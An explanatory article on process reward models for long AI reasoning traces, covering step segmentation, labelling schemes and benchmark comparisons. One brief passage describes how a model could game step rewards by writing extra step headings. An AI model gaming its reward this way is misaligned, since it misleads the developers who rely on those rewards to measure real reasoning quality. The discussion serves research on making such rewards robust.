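# Process reward models for very long reasoning traces

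## What a process reward model does, and how a thinking trace differs from a written solution

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a piece of reasoning, usually a large language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, to train the language model further, or to choose examples for training another one. The alternative is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An outcome reward is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but it doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong, and it gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

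Researchers designed most PRMs for orderly solutions of a few dozen steps at most. Reasoning models, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, first write a thinking trace, the text in which the model works on the problem, with false starts and corrections left in. They then write the final response, a shorter and tidier solution. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), and it usually doesn't mark where one step ends and the next begins. Researchers don't yet know how well step scoring works on such text.

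### How a PRM scores a step

Call the problem $x$ and the steps of the solution $s_1, \ldots, s_T$. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step $t$ as

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_1, \ldots, s_t)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a model with adjustable weights $\theta$ that outputs a single number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. The score is for step $t$, but the model's input also includes the problem and all the earlier steps, because whether a line like "so x = 7" is right depends on what came before it.

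The formula describes a discriminative PRM, which scores text without generating any. It needs the end of each step to be marked. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Their PRM then made a prediction after the last token of each step. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for reasoning models, ends each step with a special token, and the PRM learns to predict a plus or minus sign right after it. Training uses only the predictions at those positions.

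A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so each step's score depends only on the text up to that point. One pass over the whole solution therefore produces all the scores, but the score of step 3 doesn't reflect anything in step 9.

A generative verifier writes out its own check of the reasoning, then gives a verdict that depends on that check. It has more room to work through a calculation than a discriminative PRM, but it uses more compute because it generates new text for every judgement.

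### Where the step labels come from

A PRM learns from labeled steps, say $y_t = 1$ for a good step and $y_t = 0$ for a bad one. Getting these labels is the hard part, and once they exist, training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, $-[y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)]$, which is large when the model is confident and wrong.

OpenAI paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. Some solutions had more steps than labels, because labelling stopped at the first wrong step. Since labelling was expensive, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current PRM rated highly. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. In a smaller simulated experiment, they estimated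 that selecting solutions this way made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without labellers. They took a solution up to some step and had a language model finish it $N$ times. Each of these continuations is a rollout, and a program can check whether its answer $a_j$ matches the known correct answer $a^*$. The step then gets a Monte Carlo label, in a soft or a hard version:

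$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They ran eight rollouts from each step, so a step from which three succeed has a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. They used this method to label about 440,000 solutions, and trained on the hard labels because those fitted ordinary language-model training. Monte Carlo labels differ in meaning from human ones, because the soft label estimates the step's value, which is the probability that reasoning continued from that point will end in the correct answer. A step with an arithmetic slip can still have a high value if the model that writes the rollouts tends to catch the slip.

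The remaining option is to have a strong language model judge each step. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o this way for one part of its training rewards. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers a system that answers questions by searching documents, took its step labels from the open model QwQ-32B. A human audit of 50 runs found 84% agreement with those labels. That is decent, but almost all the training examples in *PRO-Step* came from the first three steps of a run, so it is weak evidence of how well a model can judge step 300.

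### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers to a problem and keeping the one the scorer rates highest. The step scores must first be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Wang and colleagues took the minimum. When OpenAI's PRM chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, 78.2% of its choices were right on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. On newer exam questions in maths and science, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a plain majority vote. The two reward models had been trained on quite different data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment with identical solutions. Step scores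 can also guide a search, in which the program drops weak partial solutions before the model uses tokens to finish them.

There is some evidence that step scores help more when solutions have more steps. Wang and colleagues ran best-of-256 with three solution-writing models, and with all three the PRM beat an outcome model by more on MATH than on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. In the clearest case, the lead was 4.1 points on MATH and 1.4 on GSM8K. They suggested this was because GSM8K problems take fewer steps. That may be right, but GSM8K scores were already at 90% or more, which left little room for any scorer to improve them.

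The second use is reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and gave a reward after every step instead of once at the end. Accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the rewards came from an outcome model.

Much current training relies on a different algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each response $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is the reward minus the group's average:

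$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes this centring of rewards within a group. If the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in a response shares the same advantage, whether the response has 500 tokens or 80,000, so a good idea gets the same credit as the dead end before it. Step scores can give the two different credit, which is a large part of their appeal for long reasoning.

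Developers also use PRMs to score a large pool of worked examples, then fine-tune a smaller model on the highest-scoring ones.

All of these uses test a PRM indirectly. A direct test compares its judgments of individual steps with experts' labels. Precision (P) is the share of the steps it flags as wrong that really are wrong, and recall (R) is the share of the wrong steps that it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 steps are wrong, and a PRM flags 20 steps, including 8 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which here is about 53%.

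ProcessBench, a benchmark that Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, is a common test of this sort. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step, if any, in each solution, and the scorer has to locate that step or report that there is none. Its version of F1 is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a scorer that never reports an error gets zero.

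### A trace beside its final response

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces outsiders could read. Zou and colleagues print an abridged R1 trace and the final response. The model was asked whether the Fourier transform of a sine wave is imaginary if the wave is cut off after one full period on either side of zero. The rows below follow the order of each text but do not match line for line.

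| Thinking trace | Final response |
|---|---|
| "Let me first see the definition of the signal definition …" | "Let me answer step-by-step." |
| "Break the exponential into sine terms, we have …" | "Step 1: the Fourier transform of the signal is defined as …" |
| "Let me revisit the given term for $x_1(t)$ …" | "Step 2: We use the identity as …" |
| "Wait, if the function is odd …" | "Step 3: Substituting into the integral …" |
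| "… the Fourier transform is imaginary." | "… the result is purely imaginary." |

A PRM can score the right-hand column after each numbered step, but the left-hand column has no numbered steps. It starts on the integral, returns to the definition of the signal, which it has already covered, and then switches to a different idea, that the signal is an odd function. That idea is enough to settle the problem, because a real, odd signal always has a purely imaginary transform. It is then unclear whether the work on the integral was a good step, a wasted one or a detour that led to the better idea. This question doesn't arise in the final response, which goes straight through the integral and doesn't mention the odd-function idea in the lines shown.

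Longer traces have much more of this. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that R1 consistently defines the problem, works towards an interim answer, and then repeatedly reconsiders it before committing. Words like "wait" and "alternatively" often introduce a change of course, in which the model may retract an earlier claim or try a new approach. Many of the later cycles only revisit formulations that the model has already examined, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons in a similar way to R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss has a very different pattern, so a rule that looks for "wait" in one model's traces may find little in another's.

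Thinking traces are messy partly because of how the models are trained. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, using GRPO and rewarded it for a correct answer in the correct format. The reward did not depend on whether the model separated its steps neatly or cut out dead ends. OpenAI's 2023 solutions had clean step boundaries because researchers trained the model to produce them.

Zou and colleagues also tested how well PRMs built for tidy solutions work on traces. They used several PRMs to rank 59,000 traces by average step score, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each PRM's top 1,000, and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Training on 1,000 random traces gave 68.4% accuracy. The Math-Shepherd PRM's selection did no better, at 67.8%, while that of the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 77.0%, close to the 78.8% from a human-selected set. They took the results to show that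 existing PRMs are not ready for traces. That seems a bit strong, since the best one clearly detected something useful. When the same 72-billion-parameter PRM scored only the final responses, accuracy rose to 77.8%, a difference of four problems.

### How long the traces are

Developers now publish figures for output length. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has a setting for reasoning effort, and raising it from 25 to 100 increases its average output, including the final response, from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026, a competition for strong school students. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of much harder competition problems, the average grows from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. The extra text helps on the harder set, where accuracy rises from 25.3% to 65.6%. But Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 had a best range of trace lengths for each problem, and that its accuracy dropped beyond that range.

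Other 2026 models produce traces of similar length. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted problems into four levels, and correct solutions were rare in all but the easiest. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 averaged between about 54,000 and 68,000 output tokens per problem, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro between 20,000 and 27,000. The models switched strategy more often per thousand tokens as the problems got harder, so the traces that are hardest to judge may also have the most branches. The upper limits are well above these averages, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gave the model a context window (the total text it can handle at once) of 384,000 tokens for tests at maximum effort.

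Wang and colleagues trained all their models with a maximum sequence length of 512 tokens. The average response on the Apex problems at full effort is 168 times that length. If a step takes 50 tokens, which is only a guess, that response has about 1,700 steps, compared with about 11 labels for a solution in PRM800K.

At that size, every part of the procedure has to be reconsidered. The text has no marked steps, so someone has to decide what counts as one. A label has to make sense even for a step that the model retracts two thousand tokens later. The trace may not fit in the scorer's context window, or the scorer may use it poorly even if it fits. Eight rollouts from each of 11 short steps take a modest amount of compute, but eight from each of 1,700 steps take a huge amount, especially when many of the rollouts run to tens of thousands of tokens. The scores then have to be combined into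 a single number. If a PRM wrongly marks one good step in a hundred as bad, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about a tenth of flawless 11-step solutions and in practically every flawless trace of 1,700 steps.

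## Dividing a trace into steps when it has no clear boundaries

A PRM scores a trace step by step, so the trace must first be divided into steps. This division is called segmentation. Thinking traces contain line breaks, but these don't reliably separate one thought from the next.

### What a usable step needs

A scorer must be able to judge each step from the problem and the preceding text. "So we have:" can't be judged because it makes no claim. Steps should also be a sensible size. Judging a trivial step provides almost no information, and a long run of easy passes can obscure the one verdict that matters. A step with several claims still gets only one verdict, even when some of the claims are right and others are wrong.

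The division should also be the same each time, because a label on step 40 is useless if step 40 covers different text the next time someone divides the trace.

It is hard to divide a trace both consistently and by meaning. A simple rule gives the same result every time but ignores what the text means, while a language model can take meaning into account but may divide the same text differently on a second attempt.

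Here is an invented passage from a trace. The problem is to find the longer side of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 21. The line numbers are only for reference, but the blank lines are part of the text.

```
 1   Let the sides be a and b. The perimeter is 20, so

 2   a + b = 20

 3   and the area gives ab = 21.

 4   So a and b are the roots of

 5   t² - 20t + 21 = 0

6   Wait, the perimeter counts each side twice.
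 7   So a + b = 20 is wrong. It should be a + b = 10.

 8   Then t² - 10t + 21 = 0,
 9   so t = 3 or t = 7.

10   The longer side is 7.
```

Line 2 is a mistake. Line 5 follows correctly from lines 2 and 3, but it isn't true of this rectangle. Lines 6 and 7 identify the mistake, and everything after them is right.

### Cutting by rule

The most common rule puts a boundary at every blank line (two newline characters in a row). It takes almost no compute and always splits a given trace the same way. It divides the rectangle passage into eight steps, but two of them, lines 1 and 4, are unfinished sentences that give a scorer little to evaluate.

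Real solutions have the same problem. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show a solution by a small Qwen model where the rule splits the simplification of one term across at least five pieces. One piece contains only the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", and the equation comes in the next piece. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) add in *Reasoning Jury* that a blank line can fall inside a piece of code or a list of cases. The rule can also make steps too big, because some models rarely leave blank lines.

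Steps seem to be shorter in long traces. Xiong and colleagues found that the rule cut ordinary solutions into about ten steps of just over 70 tokens each, but cut responses from most open thinking models into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. At 30 tokens per step, the average response on the MathArena Apex problems, which is 86,100 tokens long, would have about 2,900 steps.

*Reasoning Jury* uses a stricter rule. A blank line counts as a boundary only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This joins lines 1 to 3 of the rectangle passage into one sensible step, since neither "so" nor the equation ends a sentence. But the equation on line 5 has no full stop either, so the next step runs from line 4 to line 7 and contains a false equation, the text identifying the problem, and the correction. The rule also needs blank lines, so it doesn't help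 with a model that uses single line breaks. How much the rule improves judging is unknown, because Wang and colleagues tested their system on Hard2Verify and DeltaBench, two benchmarks that come with their own step boundaries.

A program can also divide a trace by token count instead of by sentence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set a budget of roughly $M$ tokens per step and move each boundary forward to the next line break. They also limit the number of steps to $K$, raising $M$ when a trace would exceed that limit. If $K$ were 100, an 86,100-token response would have steps of about 861 tokens.

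Setting a maximum number of steps is appealing for long traces because the number of judgements stops growing, but the steps get coarser and a boundary can fall anywhere in an argument. In the rectangle passage, a budget that ran out partway through line 6 would leave "Wait, the perimeter counts each side twice" at the end of one step and the correction at the start of the next. The maximum also makes the size of every step depend on the final length of the trace, so a program can't fix the boundaries while the model is still writing. That isn't a problem for Li and colleagues, who use the steps once the trace is finished to decide which parts of an overlong trace to penalise, but it would be for a search that drops weak partial solutions early.

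### Cutting with a language model

The obvious way to divide a trace by meaning is to ask a language model to insert the boundaries. Xiong and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B. They told the model that each step should serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out a self-contained calculation, and that a new step should begin when the reasoning moves to a new phase, for example from solving for a variable to checking the answer. The model copies out the trace with a tag at the start and end of each step. A program then joins the steps back together and discards the attempt unless the result matches the original exactly.

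The check matters because a model copying a long text may silently correct mistakes that the scorer should find. But an exact match is hard to achieve for a long trace. Suppose the model makes one copying error per 10,000 tokens. It would copy a 700-token solution perfectly about 93% of the time, and an 86,100-token response about once in 5,500 attempts. Processing the trace in shorter windows would help, although the window edges would also be arbitrary boundaries.

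The division can also change from run to run, even when the text is copied exactly. Xiong and colleagues generated eight segmentations of each solution, and all eight could pass the exact-copy check with boundaries in different places. *Reasoning Jury* cites this instability as one reason for using a punctuation rule instead.

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a model list the steps and describe what the reasoning model is doing in each, instead of copying the trace. The prompt tells the model not to merge similar steps and to keep repetition and hesitation, which is sensible because a summary would naturally leave those out. The lists are still short, with averages between 27 and 32 steps per trace across five Qwen3.5 models. For the largest model, the average was 31.7 steps for responses that averaged 7,162 tokens, or roughly 226 tokens per step. Steps of 30 tokens would have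 given nearly 240 steps. The model probably merged some steps despite the instruction, but this is hard to check because a program can't match a description to an exact stretch of text.

*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) seems to have the neatest solution. A program first cuts the trace into small fragments at every line break and sentence end. The language model then decides, for each gap between fragments, whether to place a step marker there. The program supplies all the other text, so the model cannot rewrite any of it. Each decision takes one generated token, and the model can reuse its earlier processing of the trace. For an 86,100-token trace with 2,900 gaps, the model generates 2,900 tokens instead of copying out all 86,100.

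The model can't put a boundary inside a fragment, but this matters little when the fragments are single sentences or lines. A bigger worry is that Aichberger and colleagues stopped after ten completed steps, because they mainly needed early points in failed solutions where a different approach might work. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the boundaries stay sensible 50,000 tokens into a trace.

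### The same passage under three divisions

The table shows how the blank-line rule, the punctuation rule and a boundary-marking model would divide the rectangle passage. The first two divisions follow mechanically from the text. The third is one plausible result, since a different model or prompt might put a boundary elsewhere.

| Method | Steps, by line number | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
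| Blank lines | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6–7 / 8–9 / 10 | Lines 1 and 4 have nothing to judge. Line 2 is wrong. Line 5 is wrong, or valid given line 2. The rest are right. |
| Punctuation and blank line | 1–3 / 4–7 / 8–9 / 10 | Lines 1–3 are wrong. Lines 4–7 contain both an error and its correction. The rest are right. |
| Boundary-marking model | 1–3 / 4–5 / 6–7 / 8–10 | Lines 1–3 are wrong. Lines 4–5 are wrong, or valid given line 2. The rest are right. |

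Suppose the scorer marks a step wrong if it asserts a false equation, and right otherwise. Splitting at blank lines gives eight steps, of which six are right, or 75%. Each of the other two methods gives four steps, of which two are right, or 50%. A system that averages step scores would therefore rate the same passage differently just because of where the boundaries fell.

The punctuation rule puts the false equation in line 5 and its correction in the same step, so the scorer has to give lines 4 to 7 a single verdict. Marking them right lets the false equation pass, but if the scorer marks them wrong, training on that verdict penalises the model for noticing its own mistake. The boundary-marking model puts the equation and the correction in separate steps, so a scorer can credit the correction without approving line 5.

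### Having the generator mark its own steps

All these methods divide a text that already exists. The alternative is to have the reasoning model mark the steps while it writes.

The direct way to get clear boundaries is to require step markers and penalise the model when they are missing. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to begin each step with a "### Step" heading. A response with an invalid format gets neither the reward for its steps nor the reward for its format. The boundaries are then unambiguous, because the same program checks the format and assigns rewards to stretches of text.

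This only works for models the developer controls, not for traces that other models have already written. The model can also learn to exploit the markers. If each good-looking step earned a fixed reward, the model could earn more by writing more headings. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards* avoids most of this problem by rewarding a step only when it makes the correct answer more likely, under the model's own probabilities, than it was after any earlier step, so simply adding a heading gains little. But the longest responses in those experiments were 4,096 tokens, and it isn't clear that a model would keep to the format through a trace ten or twenty times as long. Numbered headings might also discourage the backtracking that makes thinking traces useful.

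Xiong and colleagues trained the generator, a Qwen2.5 model, to mark step boundaries as it writes. They had it write 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems and kept up to four correct ones per problem. Llama-3.1-70B then divided these into steps by the purpose-based rules. The researchers discarded the segmentations that failed the copying check and fine-tuned the Qwen model on the rest.

The fine-tuned models solved problems about as well as before. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems went from 44.2% to 44.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and stayed at 73.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The solutions were slightly longer but had fewer steps, down from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger.

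The generator was trained on correct solutions from a model that doesn't write thinking traces, so its training data probably contained few retractions and dead ends, which are where boundaries matter most in long traces. Xiong and colleagues expected self-segmentation to help thinking models in particular, but they didn't have the resources to test it.

### Grouping steps into sections

Another option is to keep the steps small and group them into sections that each cover one sub-task, such as deriving a formula or checking a special case. A trace with 1,700 steps might have a few dozen sections, few enough for a person to label. A scorer could judge the sections first and then check individual steps only in the sections that seem bad.

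Each section combines several steps, so dividing a trace into sections gives up some precision about where an error is. It also assumes that the model finishes one sub-task before it starts another, which often isn't true. In the rectangle passage, lines 1 to 3 set up the equations, lines 4 and 5 begin to solve them, and lines 6 and 7 go back to the setup. If a section must be continuous, the setup becomes two sections with an abandoned attempt between them. If the program can put lines 1 to 3 and lines 6 to 7 in the same section, that section contains both the wrong equation and the right one, and "the text before it" no longer has a clear meaning.

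### How much the division affects a judge

Xiong and colleagues also measured whether their segmentation produces a better judge. Starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they trained several judges on solutions cut at blank lines and several on self-segmented solutions, then tested them on ProcessBench. The judges with supervised training gave a verdict directly, while those with reinforcement learning wrote out some reasoning first. In the table below, "any success" means the hard Monte Carlo label, here from 16 rollouts, and a "ratio" label compares the success rate after the step with the rate before it.

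| Judge | Blank lines | Self-segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, any-success labels | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised, ratio labels | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, any-success labels | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, ratio labels | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Self-segmentation added 3.7 and 5.2 points for the judges trained by reinforcement learning, and essentially nothing for the others. Xiong and colleagues think that it removes uninformative steps and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise. That is plausible, but the judges that improved were also the ones that wrote out their reasoning, and a fuller step gives such a judge more to reason about. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

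The gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Both reinforcement-learning judges improved on all four problem sets in ProcessBench, and each gained most on the two sets of olympiad-level problems. However, the supervised judge with any-success labels rose by 5.6 points on GSM8K and fell by 5.0 on MATH, changes as large as the gains themselves, even though its average was nearly the same under both divisions.

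ProcessBench comes with its own steps, so these figures show the effect of training on better units rather than judging them at test time. Self-segmentation had a clearer effect on the amount of training data, which fell 37%, from 5.46 million steps to 3.46 million, with each step needing its own rollouts.

### A case where no division helped

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a failure in an appendix to *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) on two sets of synthetic puzzles. In the first set, the model works out the price of a restaurant dish from a chain of price comparisons. In the second, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. Half the puzzles have no answer, and the model should recognise this.

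Outcome rewards alone didn't work on the price puzzles. After GRPO training, all three models answered "Unknown" every time, which is the right answer to exactly half of the puzzles. Step rewards should help, because GRPO provides no training signal when every response in a group earns the same reward.

Liu and colleagues tried dividing the reasoning at sentence ends, at newlines, and at step tags they prompted the models to add. They scored the steps with a language model, with a program that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. They also varied how they combined the step rewards with the outcome reward. None of these methods gave a useful training signal for any of the models on either set of puzzles, and the rewards that seemed plausible were specific to one kind of puzzle.

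The appendix gives no figures and doesn't vary the segmentation on its own, so we can't tell from it which part was at fault. But unclear steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation. For the price puzzles, the models were told to give exactly one dish's price in each step, and it is hard to think of a clearer unit. The models may have been too weak at the start, when they solved fewer than 1% of the answerable price puzzles. Yet two of the three reached at least 94% accuracy overall when they trained on easier puzzles first, without step rewards. A clear division evidently isn't enough to make step rewards work, even on responses of at most 6,144 tokens.

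### Whether a right division exists

One could object that dividing a trace into steps is misguided because nobody can say what a step is. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the aim of the research. If no fact determines where a step ends, a step score measures the segmentation method as much as the reasoning, as the drop from 75% to 50% on the rectangle passage suggests.

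A scorer needs units that are consistent and that it can check, even if they aren't the one true division of the trace. Similarly, centimetres are fine for measuring a table even though they aren't natural divisions of it.

There is decent evidence from real thinking traces that crude units can be useful. Belkhiter and colleagues cut traces at line breaks, used a small classifier to tag each piece with one of 13 types, such as "verification", and stopped generation when the tags shifted from building an answer to checking it. This reduced output by 20% to 50% on standard benchmarks with similar accuracy, though the trade-off was worse on harder problems. Li and colleagues used token budgets to shorten a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's average output from 9,775 tokens to 3,486, while its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%.

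But neither system judges whether a step is correct, so a slightly misplaced boundary does little harm. Generation stops a few lines late, or a penalty lands on the neighbouring sentence. Boundaries matter more when each step is judged for correctness, because the step then has to make a checkable claim. A program that cut the text every seven tokens would be perfectly consistent, but almost none of its steps would make one. The reply is right that many divisions will do, but whether a step is checkable depends on what the text means, which rules out many simple rules.

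The effect of segmentation also depends on how the step verdicts are combined into a reward. Part of the reward in *SCOPE-RL* is the share of steps that a judge labels useful. If a trace has ten useful steps and ten redundant ones, the share is 50%, but if the parser splits each useful step in two, it rises to 67%. The reward in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards* is much less sensitive to segmentation. Its step rewards add up to the total improvement from the start of the trace to the best point reached, so splitting a step mostly divides its credit between the two halves. Scores based on the share of useful steps are comparable only between traces segmented the same way, and a published average means little unless the segmentation method is reported too.

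Even a perfect division of the rectangle passage into steps would not settle whether a scorer should call line 5 right or wrong. The line follows from what the model had written so far, but it is false, and the model withdraws the assumption behind it two lines later.

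## What a step's label means when later steps can correct it

Whether a scorer should mark line 5 of the rectangle passage right or wrong depends on what the label means. Developers of early PRMs could mostly ignore this question, because labels like those in PRM800K stopped at the first error. Developers who train on such data either leave out the later steps or count them all as wrong.

Labelling steps only up to the first mistake makes sense for a model that never goes back to correct itself. Once such a model has mistakenly written a + b = 20, everything it derives from that equation is unreliable, so labelling those later steps isn't very useful. Stopping early also saves labellers' time.

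Labeling steps only up to the first error fails on a trace that recovers. The first error in the rectangle passage is on line 2, so the labels end before the model finds the mistake, and the PRM never gets an example of a good correction. Counting the later steps as wrong is worse, because the PRM then learns to give a low score to "It should be a + b = 10", which is probably the most valuable line in the passage.

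### Three meanings of "correct"

A label can mean that the step makes no new mistake if we take the earlier steps as given. It can mean that the derivation the model now relies on has no unresolved error. Or it can mean that the model is likely to reach the right answer from this point, which is the step's value.

The table applies all three to the rectangle passage, divided into five steps. The rollout counts are invented but plausible for a model that usually catches the perimeter mistake.

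| Step | Valid in itself? | Derivation free of unresolved error? | Successful rollouts, of 8 | Label if labelling stops at the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. a + b = 20 and ab = 21 | No | No | 6 | Wrong |
| 2. So t² − 20t + 21 = 0 | Yes | No | 5 | None |
| 3. Wait, a + b should be 10 | Yes | Yes | 8 | None |
| 4. So t² − 10t + 21 = 0, and t = 3 or 7 | Yes | Yes | 8 | None |
| 5. The longer side is 7 | Yes | Yes | 8 | None |

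Step 2 is valid algebra on a false premise, so it gets different labels under the first two meanings. Under the hard Monte Carlo label, which needs only one successful rollout, all five steps count as correct, including the false equation in step 1. If a weaker model wrote the rollouts and never rechecked the perimeter, steps 1 and 2 might have no successful rollouts, even though their text would be the same. Value can also be low when the reasoning is flawless, for instance on a hard problem that the model rarely finishes.

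The best meaning for a label depends on how it will be used. Someone checking a proof for mistakes wants the first. A search program deciding whether to continue a partial solution needs the second or third, since how the model got to a good position matters little. The choice is harder for reinforcement learning, because a reward for local validity gives step 2 full credit for carefully setting up the wrong equation, while a reward for value gives step 1 a decent score for a false claim.

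*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses the third meaning to find where a trace fails. It treats a partial trace as unrecoverable if fewer than 10% of the rollouts from it succeed, and notes that a local validity checker may flag a different step in long traces that revise earlier work. In the example, a local checker flags step 1, but success never becomes unlikely, so the trace has no point of failure by this definition.

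Many errors in traces with correct answers are harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 traces and found 24 that had a correct answer but at least one reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly repaired it. Seven had errors in side claims, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Exploratory reasoning is also hard for people to label, and in a pilot it caused more disagreement between annotators than anything else.

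*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a trace depend on each other, likewise found that errors in single steps seldom affect the final answer. Often the model never uses the erroneous step. In a manual check, 90% of these unused errors came from backtracking, local checks or temporary assumptions. Temporary assumptions are awkward to label because they may be deliberately false, as in a proof by contradiction. The study concludes that best-of-N selection based only on step validity will probably do poorly on thinking traces.

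### Labelling the steps after an error

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing PRMs can handle corrected mistakes. They collected two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Solutions in the first set had no errors, while those in the second contained wrong steps that the model later corrected. Three PRMs then judged whether each solution was correct.

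| PRM | Accuracy on error-free solutions | Accuracy on repaired solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

These big drops don't show that the PRMs misjudged individual steps. A PRM trained to score local validity should flag a wrong step even if a later step corrects it. If the verdict on a solution depends on its worst step, the PRM will reject the repaired solution even though it scored the steps as trained.

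Yang and colleagues proposed two rules for labelling the steps that follow an error:

- **Error propagation:** a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step is right if it corrects the earlier mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

The rules label steps 1 and 2 of the rectangle passage wrong and steps 3 to 5 right, which matches the second meaning in the table. They don't cover steps unrelated to the mistake. For example, if the model had written after step 2 that both sides must be positive, that step would neither build on the false sum nor correct it.

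Error cessation also requires the labeller to recognise a real correction. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted notes pointing out an early error into traces by the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. While the model was still on its first solution, it fixed the error in 67.1% of cases, and in 32.4% it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same error. When the model had moved on to later alternative solutions, these fake corrections rose to 64.2%, and in another 31.1% of cases it didn't correct the error at all. Unprompted corrections may be genuine more often, but a labeller can't assume that every "Wait" marks a repair.

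Genuine repairs may also be rare late in a trace. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models and studied the reflections that followed the first candidate answer. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. But this count leaves out repairs made before the first candidate answer, like the one in the rectangle passage, and those could be much more common.

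Yang and colleagues put their two rules in a prompt for OpenAI's o1 to produce labels at scale. They collected 1.7 million samples, apparently counted in steps, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. In a check, human annotators accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The annotators could see each judge's verdict and reasons, which may have made them more likely to agree, but this wouldn't explain such a large gap between the judges.

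The resulting PRM had the highest F1 on a test of individual steps. F1 combines precision, the share of approved steps that are correct, and recall, the share of correct steps that the PRM approves.

| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 |
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 |
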